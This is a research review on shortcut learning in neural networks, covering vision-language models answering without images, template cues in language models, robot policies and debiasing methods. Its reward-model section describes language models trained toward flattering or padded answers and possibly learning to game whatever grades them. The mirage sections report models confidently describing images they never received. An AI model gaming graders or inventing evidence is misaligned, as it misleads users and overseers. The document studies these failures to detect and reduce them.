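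Puli and colleagues had earlier attributed shortcuts largely to the way cross-entropy training maximises the margin. The penalty on large outputs that Pezeshki and colleagues used is meant to prevent this. Lim and colleagues prove that, as the penalty becomes very strong, a linear network's decision boundary approaches the one that squared loss would give. That boundary can still favour the shortcut, so maximising the margin is not the only cause.

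They also examined a pretrained ResNet-18 on the pasted birds and on photographs of faces. Labels based on the shortcut matched the leading patterns in the network's kernel better than the correct labels did. This fits the theory, but the researchers had chosen the shortcut labels by looking at the network's predictions, so some agreement was likely. They add that the measure can miss a shortcut. A cluster centre farther from zero also has a larger eigenvalue, they note, but can have less influence on the final decision boundary.

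### When the preference helps

The preference for easy cues also helps to explain why large networks often do well on new data, even though they can memorise training sets with random labels. Both papers on gradient starvation suggest that learning the strongest cues first prevents a network from fitting the peculiarities of individual examples. If the strongest cues also hold where the model is used, starving the weaker ones reduces overfitting. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the case where they do not hold with a chess book that marks the best moves with red arrows. A network that learned to follow the arrows would get every position in the book right without learning chess.

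The preference for simplicity can also do harm when there is no obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a model can do worse on one group because that group's examples are more complex for it. This can happen even when the training data contain equal numbers from each group, so balancing group sizes would not solve the problem.

### What makes a cue easy

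Most of the proofs cover linear networks, networks with one hidden layer, or networks so wide that their kernel hardly changes during training. Networks used in practice learn new features as they train, which can change how easy a cue is to use. It is also hard to define a single cue in ordinary data. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because features had no general, rigorous definition. They provide one and show simplicity bias under it, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

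Architecture affects which cues are easy to learn, and this may be why the fully connected and convolutional networks learned different rules for the stars and moons. But a cue can be easy for many architectures, as the digits were for all four image networks in Shah and colleagues' experiment. Hermann and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks tended to favour whichever of two equally predictive cues was easier to read from their internal features before training.

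Pretraining changes those starting features. In the experiment with pasted birds, Hermann and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet helped, perhaps because the network had already learned to ignore some changes in an image. But they compared a pretrained ResNet-50, in which they trained only the last layer, with a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, so the differences in network size and in how much of each network was trained may explain part of the benefit.

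Evidence about the effect of model size is weaker still. Adding layers increased the bias in Hermann and colleagues' small networks, but their experiment kept the data fixed and used no pretraining. Large language models have far more parameters and learn from much more varied text, which may make an intended cue easier to use or supply more counterexamples to a shortcut. Comparing a small model with a large one cannot separate the effect of size from that of data unless both learned from the same data.

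## Unintended cues in large language and vision-language models

Large language models learn from broad data that may contain more counterexamples to a shortcut, as do vision-language models, which also take images as input. But broad training could also make unintended cues more useful, because a model that has learned many facts about the world can often predict an answer without the evidence it was meant to use. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show signs of both effects.

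### Answering questions about missing images

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images from six benchmarks meant to test visual understanding, three medical and three general. They gave the questions to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 without mentioning that anything was missing. For each model and benchmark they calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

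On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

This score makes no allowance for guessing. One of the medical benchmarks has only yes-or-no questions, so a model that scored 75% with the images and flipped a coin without them would have a mirage score of 67%. For three of the models, Asadi and colleagues also give the number of questions answered correctly without images on three benchmarks, from which we can calculate the scores separately:

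| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% |
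| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% |

These nine scores average 63%. The paper states that every model got more of its accuracy from the text than from the images, but by these figures Gemini 3 Pro gained more from the images on the first two benchmarks. Questions in MedXpertQA-MM have five options, so guessing would score 20%. If we subtract 20 points from the accuracies with and without images, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 64% of its accuracy on that benchmark and Gemini 3 Pro kept 31%. All three models did much better than chance without the images.

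The researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter language model that could not process images on the public training questions of ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the frontier models they tested and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. The model is a partial-input baseline, like the classifiers that labelled sentence pairs from the hypothesis alone. Training on the public set, which contains more than 570,000 questions from the same source, gave it an advantage over the frontier models and the radiologists. The result therefore shows that the wording and answer options of ReXVQA contain strong cues, but it is weak evidence of how well anyone reads X-rays.

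These cues can include implausible wrong options, diagnoses that are much more common than others, and test questions that may have leaked into the training data. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised the models' accuracy, which suggests that they had learned patterns specific to it. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 31B scored 100% on one multiple-choice test without images by choosing the third option every time. On a task about counting visible floors, all three models tested without images always answered "3" and were right 43% of the time.

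### Mirages and guesses

Asadi and colleagues call it a mirage when a model confidently describes an image it was not given. They wrote 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" and submitted them with no image. On average, the models described visual details this way more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions common in benchmark tests, the rate rose to 90 to 100% for most models. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) found rates of 57.3 to 75.0% across 14 models.

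A model in this "mirage mode" behaves differently from one told to guess. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess on the same questions, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, mirage mode did better in 23, guessing did better in 5, and the two tied in 2.

Asadi and colleagues infer that models in mirage mode use hidden patterns in the questions that they don't use when explicitly told to guess. But the instruction to guess might also make models more cautious or change how long they reason, and accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations. Benchmark builders often ask a model to guess in order to find questions that don't need an image. Under either explanation, this check will miss some of them. For this reason, *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026), a study of medical exam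 questions, removed images without telling the models.

*From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) also supports the idea that the prompt changes how a model treats missing evidence. When asked questions about photographs that did not contain enough information to answer them, eight open models declined to answer only 11.4% of the time, and three closed models 16.3%. When the prompt asked whether the question was answerable, they recognised 78.0% and 94.9% of the unanswerable questions, respectively. This direct prompt also made the models too cautious. The closed models accepted only 68.4% of the answerable questions, down from 98.0%.

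### Whether models use the text when they have the image

If a model can answer a benchmark question without the image, the question can be answered by a rule that doesn't use the image, but the model may not use that rule when the image is there. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, called the study by Asadi and colleagues "damning", but they state that they do not claim models never use images.

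The paper's own results show that the models do use the images. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on MicroVQA was 37 percentage points higher with images than without, so the images must have changed its answer to at least about 37% of the questions. For GPT-5.1, the minimum is about 18%. Questions that a model answers correctly both with and without images are ambiguous, like photographs of cows on grass, because accuracy can't show which cue the model followed.

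Asadi and colleagues tried to remove the compromised questions by deleting every question that any of the three models had answered correctly without images. This left 23 to 26% of each benchmark. Some of the deleted questions probably did need an image, because if three models guessed at random among five options, at least one of them would be right on 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% of the questions.

GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with images on the remaining MicroVQA questions, below the 20% expected from guessing. One explanation is that the deletions left many questions whose wording points to a wrong option, and that this wording still influenced GPT-5.1 when it could see the image. But the deletions would also have left a high share of questions with wrong answer keys or unusually tempting wrong options, so the low score is only weak evidence of a shortcut.

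In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for mirages inside two open models that did have the image. They labelled a response as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and as genuine if the model said it couldn't answer without the image. Simple classifiers could partly distinguish the two kinds of response using the models' internal activity. In matched pairs of responses about the same image, one classifier was right 72.2% of the time for the smaller model and 61.2% for the larger one.

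The researchers suggest that some mirages come from patterns in the text and others from a false internal picture, but they did not test this by altering the model's internal activity. Their labels are also uncertain, because a model might guess correctly from the text, then confirm the answer from the image, and so give the same answer twice.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why training puts so little pressure on a model to look. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. The best possible model that ignores images has a higher loss than the best possible model overall, but only by

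I(A; V | Q)

This quantity, the conditional mutual information, measures how much information the image adds about the answer beyond what the question provides. Suppose the image always settles a yes-or-no question. If the question gives no hint, using the image lowers the average loss by 0.69. If the wording already makes one answer 95% likely, using the image lowers the average loss by only 0.20. More data from the same source would not change these figures.

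The best model still uses the image whenever it adds anything, so the formula describes a weak incentive to use images rather than a reason to ignore them. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that gradient starvation further weakens this incentive, because the language part of the model is already well trained and leaves little error for the visual part to correct. They also point out that training data never include a question with a missing or unrelated image, so training doesn't show the model what to do in that case. Across their ten subject areas, having the image raised accuracy by between 1 and 77 percentage points, depending on the subject.

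### Newer models and screened benchmarks

Newer models lose most of their accuracy without images when the questions have been chosen to require them. Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, wrote 2,366 questions about images connected with Polish culture and language. They rewrote or removed questions that models could answer without the image. They also gave models the image and answer options without the question, and revised many of the multiple-choice questions that models could answer that way. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

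| Model | All questions | All questions, no image | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, question removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, with reasoning | 71.5 | 31.8 | 65.9 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.9 | 27.9 | 62.5 | 47.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.6 | 17.9 | 61.3 | 53.0 |
| Random guessing | 16.8 | 16.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Guessing scores almost nothing on multiple choice because a model had to pick the right answer every time the researchers rotated the options.

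Without images, Claude Sonnet 5 did hardly better than guessing. But when the researchers removed the question and kept the image and the options, its multiple-choice score fell by only about 8 points. If the options name several castles and the photograph shows one of them, a model can pick the right one without the question. Screening out the shortcut of answering without the image had left another, which is to match the options to the image.

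Other recent tests also showed large drops. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), removing the image lowered the scores of six open models by 34 to 61 percentage points. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that LLaVA, an open model, fell from 94% to 50% on 300 yes-or-no questions because it answered "no" to all of them.

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models with people on 960 questions from ten benchmarks. Six models beat people who had read the question first and could look at the picture for as long as they liked, but could not zoom in. Of the 518 questions that people got right under these conditions, only two were missed by nine or more of the eleven strong models in the comparison. If those models shared a shortcut that often failed on these benchmarks, nearly all of them should have missed more of the same questions.

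Many popular benchmarks have not been screened this carefully. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan et al., 2026) examined 23,250 questions from 18 of them. Five models answered each question eight times without the image, and the researchers removed the 40.7% of questions with an average accuracy above 50%, or above 80% for yes-or-no questions. Average text-only accuracy was 51.2% on MMMU, a widely used test of university subjects, and 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams.

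The researchers then removed questions that were too easy or faulty. The cleaned benchmark ranked 27 models almost exactly as the original had, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Image-free questions had therefore inflated scores without greatly changing the order. But the 27 models ranged from very weak to very strong, so, as in the accuracy-on-the-line experiments, the high correlation could hide changes in the order of similar models. When Asadi and colleagues cleaned their three benchmarks, the ranking of their three strong models changed on two of the benchmarks.

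### Sentence structure as a cue to the subject

Text-only language models can also rely on unintended cues. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied the link between a sentence's topic and its template, which is its sequence of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If geography questions usually share a template in the training data, a model could use the template to decide what kind of answer to give.

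To test this, they trained OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 21,606 statements of facts from Wikipedia. Each type of fact had its own template. For example, statements about countries said that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" a country. Statements about artistic genres used a different structure with the same neutral meaning. The researchers then asked for facts about countries using the genre template, and made similar swaps for other subjects. Since the sentences mean the same thing, the swap should not matter. The table shows the share of correct answers:

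| Model size | Training wording, own subject | Training wording, other subject | Paraphrase, own subject | Paraphrase, other subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The largest model's accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.40 when the template came from another subject, about as much as the smallest model's did. On paraphrases, accuracy on the model's own subject rose with model size, from 0.53 to 0.84. The larger models were therefore better at recognising a reworded request, but they still depended on the link between template and subject.

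The paper's best-known example is "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless string with the same template as "Where is Paris located?", to which a model still answered "France". This was not typical, as the 13-billion-parameter model gave the expected answer to such scrambled prompts only 13% of the time. More tellingly, replacing key words with their opposites barely affected accuracy, which stayed at 0.93 with the familiar template.

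The template predicted the subject perfectly in this training set, so the experiment shows that pretrained models can learn the shortcut but doesn't measure how often they learn it from ordinary data. The researchers therefore also tested models as released. On a tweet sentiment task with some words replaced by synonyms, OLMo-2 7B's score fell from 0.85 to 0.48 and GPT-4o's from 0.69 to 0.36 when the template was one the researchers counted as belonging to another subject.

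These drops are harder to interpret because Shaib and colleagues could not look up which templates went with which subject. Instead, they counted a template as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording. A model that fails with one wording will probably fail again after a few synonyms are swapped in, so this way of sorting templates created some of the gap. They also could not confirm that GPT-4o had trained on these data.

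### Robots that follow the scene instead of the instruction

Tests on robots can show which cue a model follows when two cues disagree. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several such models on two simulated tasks that involved picking up a bowl from different places. They recorded each task from its own camera angle, so the models could identify the task during training without using the instruction. They then paired each instruction with the other task's camera angle.

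The model π0 completed 70% of the tasks when they were paired with their familiar camera angles and none when the pairings were swapped. In 99% of the swapped trials, it attempted the task that matched the camera angle instead of the one in the instruction. This is direct evidence that the model had learned to choose tasks by camera angle, and image-free tests cannot provide such evidence.

The researchers repeated the test with a physical robot instructed to place a cup on the left or right. In training, purple cups always went left and green cups right. When the colours were swapped, the model, SmolVLA-V1, successfully followed the instruction in 57.5% of trials and followed the colour instead in 17.5%. When the purple-cup demonstrations also had a blue towel in the background, the model succeeded in every trial that matched its training, but in the swapped trials it always followed the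 visual cues instead of the instruction. This fits the earlier finding that networks rely more on cues that cover more of the image. However, the researchers trained only one copy of the model for each condition.

Neither the size nor the general benchmark performance of the vision-language model in a robot's controller predicted how well the robot resisted such cues. SmolVLA, which is much smaller than π0, never followed the camera angle in the simulated tasks, though it completed only 10% of the swapped ones. When the researchers replaced its vision-language component with Qwen2.5-VL, which had the best average benchmark score of those they tried, the robot often followed the cue.

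In the models that Gerigk and colleagues examined internally, visual information shifted the planned movement towards the cue in the early layers. The instruction corrected this in later layers of SmolVLA, but the correction was weak or absent in π0. Each experiment had only two tasks, which makes a visual shortcut unusually easy to learn. A robot trained on hundreds of tasks in the same kitchen could not identify the task from the background.

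### Cues in reward models

A reward model is a text classifier whose output helps to train another model. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and the reward model learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices. In the usual formulation, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

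Training a reward model adjusts its scores to make people's recorded choices between answers as likely as possible. This is logistic regression on pairs of answers, so any property that differs between chosen and rejected answers can help reduce the loss. One is length, because a longer answer can look more thorough. Another is agreement with the person judging, because people may favour an answer that confirms what they already think, especially if they can't easily check it.

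Suppose that, between two equally correct answers, people choose the one that is 100 words longer 60% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices gives 100 extra words a bonus of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Suppose also that, between two answers of equal length, people choose a correct answer over an incorrect one 80% of the time, so correctness is worth ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. If the reward model adds the two, an incorrect answer scores higher than a correct one once it is about 340 words longer. Few of the pairs people compared may differ that much in length, so a test on held-out comparisons could easily miss the problem.

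Using the reward model to train a language model makes the problem worse. A common method rewards high scores but penalises the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. If π₀(y) is the original probability of answer y, and β sets the strength of the penalty, the best possible result of this training is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

With β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.41 multiplies the odds of producing the longer of two equally good answers rather than the shorter one by about 58, although people had preferred the longer answer by only 3 to 2.

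An image classifier with a shortcut makes mistakes when it happens to receive an image where the cue is misleading. A reward model's shortcut determines which answers the language model learns to write, so training pushes the language model toward answers where the cue is a misleading sign of quality. In Miller and colleagues' mathematical model, a shift in a random direction hardly affects a classifier, but here training shifts the answers in exactly the direction that the reward model uses. A language model trained this way may also learn the more general strategy of getting high scores from whatever grades it.

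A larger reward model would not necessarily avoid the problem. If people do choose longer or more agreeable answers, the most accurate prediction of their choices has to take length and agreement into account. This structural conflict arises because the labels record which answer people preferred, while the builders wanted to know which was better. Length is not always misleading, since some questions need a long answer. The builders would want the reward model to score answers higher for extra information but not for extra words, and it cannot learn the difference from comparisons in which the two always go together.

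## Detecting and reducing reliance on unintended cues

Researchers have developed methods to detect whether a model relies on an unintended cue, and other methods to reduce that reliance. Most of these methods work much better when someone already knows what the cue is.

Many of the experiments use Waterbirds, an image dataset with a deliberate flaw. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of forests, lakes and oceans. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background:

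| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that used only the background would correctly classify 95% of new pictures with the same mix of birds and backgrounds. But it would misclassify every waterbird on land and every landbird on water, so its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy in the group where it does worst, would be 0%.

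### Baselines and stress tests

A partial-input baseline measures how well one part of the input predicts the label. A network trained on the Waterbirds backgrounds alone could score about 95%, but this would not show that a network trained on whole pictures uses the background. A low score doesn't rule out unintended cues either, because some cues involve more than one part of the input. For example, a classifier given only the hypothesis can't detect word overlap with the premise.

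A stress test checks whether the trained model meets a specific expectation, such as giving the same answer when the background changes. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three kinds of stress test.

The simplest way to detect reliance on an unintended cue is to split an ordinary test set by some property and compare the model's accuracy across the subgroups. This shows where a model fails but not why, since waterbirds on land might be harder to recognise for some other reason. The method also requires labels for the property and enough examples in each subgroup. A test set of 1,000 pictures with the same mix as the Waterbirds training set would contain only about 12 waterbirds on land. If a model were right about 70% of such birds, its measured accuracy would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Sagawa and colleagues avoided having so few examples by placing half of each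 kind of bird on each background in their validation and test sets.

A shifted test is useful if its shift resembles the one the model will face, but its average score can hide changes that cancel out. Suppose new backgrounds turn 10% of a model's answers from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right. Its accuracy stays the same, even though the new backgrounds changed a fifth of its answers.

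Testers can detect reliance on an unintended cue with matched pairs, which are two versions of the same input that differ in one property. They count how often the model's answer changes between the two versions. This is the most direct evidence that the property affects the output, provided that the edit changes nothing else. But it covers only the properties that somebody thought to vary.

### Maps of the evidence

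Attribution methods estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a model's answer, without requiring the user to name a cue in advance. They usually show the result as a heat map over the image. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a widely used method that works with any classifier. LIME creates many variants of an input, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple linear model to those predictions (*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, 2019). The parts of the input with the largest weights in the linear model count as the most important.

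For a photograph, LIME can make the variants by hiding patches. Suppose a classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 for a picture of an animal in snow, 0.8 when only the snow is visible, 0.2 when only the animal is visible, and 0.1 when both are hidden. The linear model that fits these numbers is

P(wolf) = 0.1 + 0.7 · snow + 0.1 · animal

where each variable is 1 if that part is visible and 0 if not. The snow has seven times the weight of the animal.

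In Ribeiro and colleagues' best-known demonstration, a classifier labelled a husky as a wolf, and LIME highlighted the snow behind the animal. The researchers had planted this cue by choosing training pictures in which the wolves, but not the huskies, stood in snow. The demonstration therefore shows that a map like this can expose an easily recognised cue, but not how often maps would reveal a cue that nobody had planted.

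LIME's linear model can also mislead. If either the snow or the animal were enough on its own for the answer "wolf", LIME would give each a weight of 0.5, although hiding just one of them would not change the answer. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* adds that the explanations are uncertain, so a single map may be unreliable.

Inspecting relevance maps one at a time is slow, and a cue that appears in only a few pictures is easy to miss. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin and colleagues proposed Spectral Relevance Analysis, which shrinks the maps for a whole dataset and groups similar ones. If a model recognised some pictures by a logo in one corner, their maps should form a group. A person still has to judge whether each group's pattern is a shortcut.

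### Can people find a cue they don't suspect?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added three cues (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background) to hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They called a model defective if adding the cue to pictures it had placed in other classes moved over 85% of them to the class associated with the cue, and normal if this happened less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

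They compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, on a similarity scale where unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. When the tag was in the picture, the defective models' maps scored between 0.47 and 0.88, depending on the task and the attribution method. The normal models' maps scored between 0.41 and 0.81, even though those models did not rely on the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on the tag. None of the four attribution methods reliably revealed reliance on the blur.

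A user who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at pictures without it, where no map can highlight it. The maps of defective and normal models differed somewhat on such pictures, but a user with only the defective model couldn't make that comparison.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants saw heat maps. Others saw scores for how much named concepts affected the answer, or the training pictures that had influenced it most. A control group saw only the model's predictions. The researchers warned half of the conditions' participants about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings:

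| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only participants who were warned and saw concept scores clearly rejected the defective model. Explanations also helped unwarned participants somewhat, since those who saw heat maps or concept scores rated the defective model one point lower than the normal one, while the control group rated the two equally. But the lower rating was a median of 3, the middle of the scale, so these participants were unsure about a model they should have rejected.

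*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. But even if an explanation contains the necessary information, a person still has to notice it.

### Sorting pictures by shortcut

A single average map can hide a shortcut that affects only some pictures. Achara and colleagues therefore compare the maps of three networks for each picture: the network under examination, a reference network trained on data where the cue does not predict the label, and a network that predicts the cue itself. An area counts towards the shortcut if the maps of the examined and cue-predicting networks are similar there in a way that the reference network's map doesn't explain. The method then finds recurring patterns among these areas, usually eight per dataset, which the researchers call shortcut groups.

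When the researchers ranked new pictures by the error rates of their groups, the riskiest fifth contained far more than a fifth of the errors. They also tested the maps by hiding an eighth of each picture in a version of Waterbirds where 98% of the training backgrounds matched the bird. Hiding the areas most closely linked to the bird lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by 26.5 percentage points, compared with 8.7 for random areas. Hiding the areas linked to the background raised accuracy by 1.3 points but slightly widened the gap between the best and worst groups. The background covers most of a picture, so much of it was still visible.

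Changing the network's internal features worked better. Achara and colleagues weakened the features from shortcut areas and strengthened those from bird areas in a vision transformer, an image network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. After five rounds, the gap between the transformer's best and worst groups fell from 41.6 points to about 24. But the reference network, which the method requires, had a gap of only 6 points. A builder with enough balanced data to train the reference network might do better to use it instead.

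The method also requires labels for the suspected cue, so it can show that a known cue works in several different ways but can't discover a cue that nobody has proposed. Achara and colleagues suggest first using other tools to find sets of pictures on which the model makes many errors, then testing possible cues one by one.

### Training for the worst group

In Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land make up just over 1% of the training set, so a network trained to minimise the average loss can neglect them at little cost. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimise the largest of the group losses:

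min over θ of [ max over g of E[ℓ(θ; X, Y) | group g] ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and g for one of the four groups. The method is called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO.

During training, each group has a weight that determines how much its examples affect the network. The program multiplies each weight by e^(η · loss), where η is a step size and loss is the group's loss, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Suppose the four weights start equal, η is 1, and one group has a loss of 2 while the others have losses of 0.1. If the program updates all four weights at once, that group's weight rises from 25% to 69%.

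Group DRO helps less when a large network fits every training picture, including the 56 rare ones, because all the group losses are then close to zero and there is almost nothing to correct. With standard settings, worst-group accuracy on new pictures was 76.9% with group DRO and 60.0% with ordinary training. A strong penalty on large weights prevented the network from fitting every picture. Worst-group accuracy then rose to 84.6% with group DRO but fell to 21.3% with ordinary training, which fit the common groups at the expense of the rare ones.

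Small groups also have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues allowed for this by adding C/√n to the loss of each group, where n is the number of examples in the group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land but only 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

The first three rows of the table below show the results after Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method. The last two rows come from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. Average accuracy assumes the same mix of groups as in training:

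| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (Sagawa and colleagues) | 63.7% | 97.0% |
| Sampling every group equally often | 88.0% | 95.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Ordinary training (Kirichenko and colleagues) | 74.9% | 98.1% |
| Retraining the last layer | 92.9% | 94.2% |

Group DRO and last-layer retraining each lower average accuracy by about four points. The background helps with birds that are hard for the network to recognise, so a network that relies on it less makes more mistakes on pictures with matching backgrounds.

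### Why retraining one layer can be enough

The last layer of a typical classifier computes weighted sums of the features from the earlier layers. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, then kept every layer but the last unchanged and trained a new last layer on held-out pictures with equal numbers from each group. This raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%.

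A new last layer can only use information that is already in the features. If the features contained information only about the background, any rule based on them would treat waterbirds and landbirds on the same background alike, and its worst-group accuracy could not exceed 50%. The features must therefore have contained information about the birds, and the original last layer gave it too little weight.

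For example, suppose a positive score means "waterbird", and the background shifts the score up or down by 3 points and the bird by 1. A waterbird on land scores 1 − 3 = −2, which is wrong. If retraining reduces the background's contribution to 0.2 without changing the network's description of the picture, the same picture scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which is right.

Another test gave similar evidence without any retraining. A network trained in the ordinary way had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test pictures and 93.7% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Another network, whose Waterbirds training pictures all had backgrounds that matched the bird, scored 38.4% on the ordinary pictures but still scored 94% on the grey ones. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5%.

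These networks had already been trained on ImageNet, so they may have learned to recognise birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with a simple digit above a second picture, as in earlier demonstrations of simplicity bias. When the digit always matched the label, the networks scored 0% in the worst group. Even so, a new linear classifier using their features identified the second picture accurately when it was another digit or an item of clothing, but less accurately when it was a car or a truck. Networks often learn an intended cue even when they hardly use it, but not always well enough for a new last layer to recover it.

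Retraining the last layer also had a limited effect on ImageNet networks' preference for texture. On pictures whose shape and texture conflict, it raised the share of shape-based choices from 21.4% to 34.0%, far below the 81% that training the whole network on repainted pictures achieved.

### Products of experts in text

In natural language inference, it would be hard to label every telltale word in every hypothesis. Product-of-experts training uses a model that sees only the hypothesis to stand in for those labels. It multiplies this biased model's probabilities by those of the main model and rescales the result:

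p(y) ∝ p_main(y | premise, hypothesis) · p_biased(y | hypothesis)

Training adjusts the main model so that the combined prediction is correct. Afterwards, the builder discards the biased model and uses the main one alone.

Suppose the word "nobody" leads the biased model to give contradiction a probability of 90% and the other two labels 5% each. The main model starts by giving each label one third, so the combined prediction is the same as the biased model's. If the correct label is contradiction, the training step pushes the main model towards it with a strength of 1 − 0.90 = 0.10. If the correct label is entailment, the strength is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. Without the biased model, it would be 1 − 0.33 = 0.67 in both cases. The main model therefore learns much less from examples where the hypothesis alone indicates the correct label than from those where it indicates a wrong one.

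In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026), a small model trained on SNLI using product-of-experts training reached 89.1% accuracy, compared with 89.3% under ordinary training. The share of its answers that matched those of a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.0%.

Despite its title, the paper uses a simpler method that weights each example by 1/(c^1.5 + ε), where c is the biased model's highest probability and ε is a constant. The weight does not depend on whether the biased model is right, so an entailed hypothesis containing "nobody" gets a low weight, although the true product of experts would emphasise it.

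The agreement figures are also hard to interpret. The paper gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another. The higher figure can't belong to this comparison, because if one model is right on 57.7% of examples and another on 89.1%, both must be right on at least 46.8%, and they can't agree on only 45.0%. If the lower figure is correct, even a perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model 45.8% of the time, so the debiased model has little excess agreement left. But fastText, a much simpler classifier, scored 67.0% from SNLI hypotheses alone. Mathew's hypothesis-only model evidently missed many of the known cues, and the debiased model could still be using them.

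Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, trained a model against a hypothesis-only classifier. The classifier learns to predict the label from the main model's internal representation of the hypothesis, while training changes that representation to make the classifier fail. They first tested this on artificial data in which the premise entailed the hypothesis if both began with the same letter. In the training data, every entailed hypothesis also contained an extra "c". An ordinary model learned to rely on the "c" and failed when it was absent. With strong enough settings, the new method scored 100% both with and without the extra "c".

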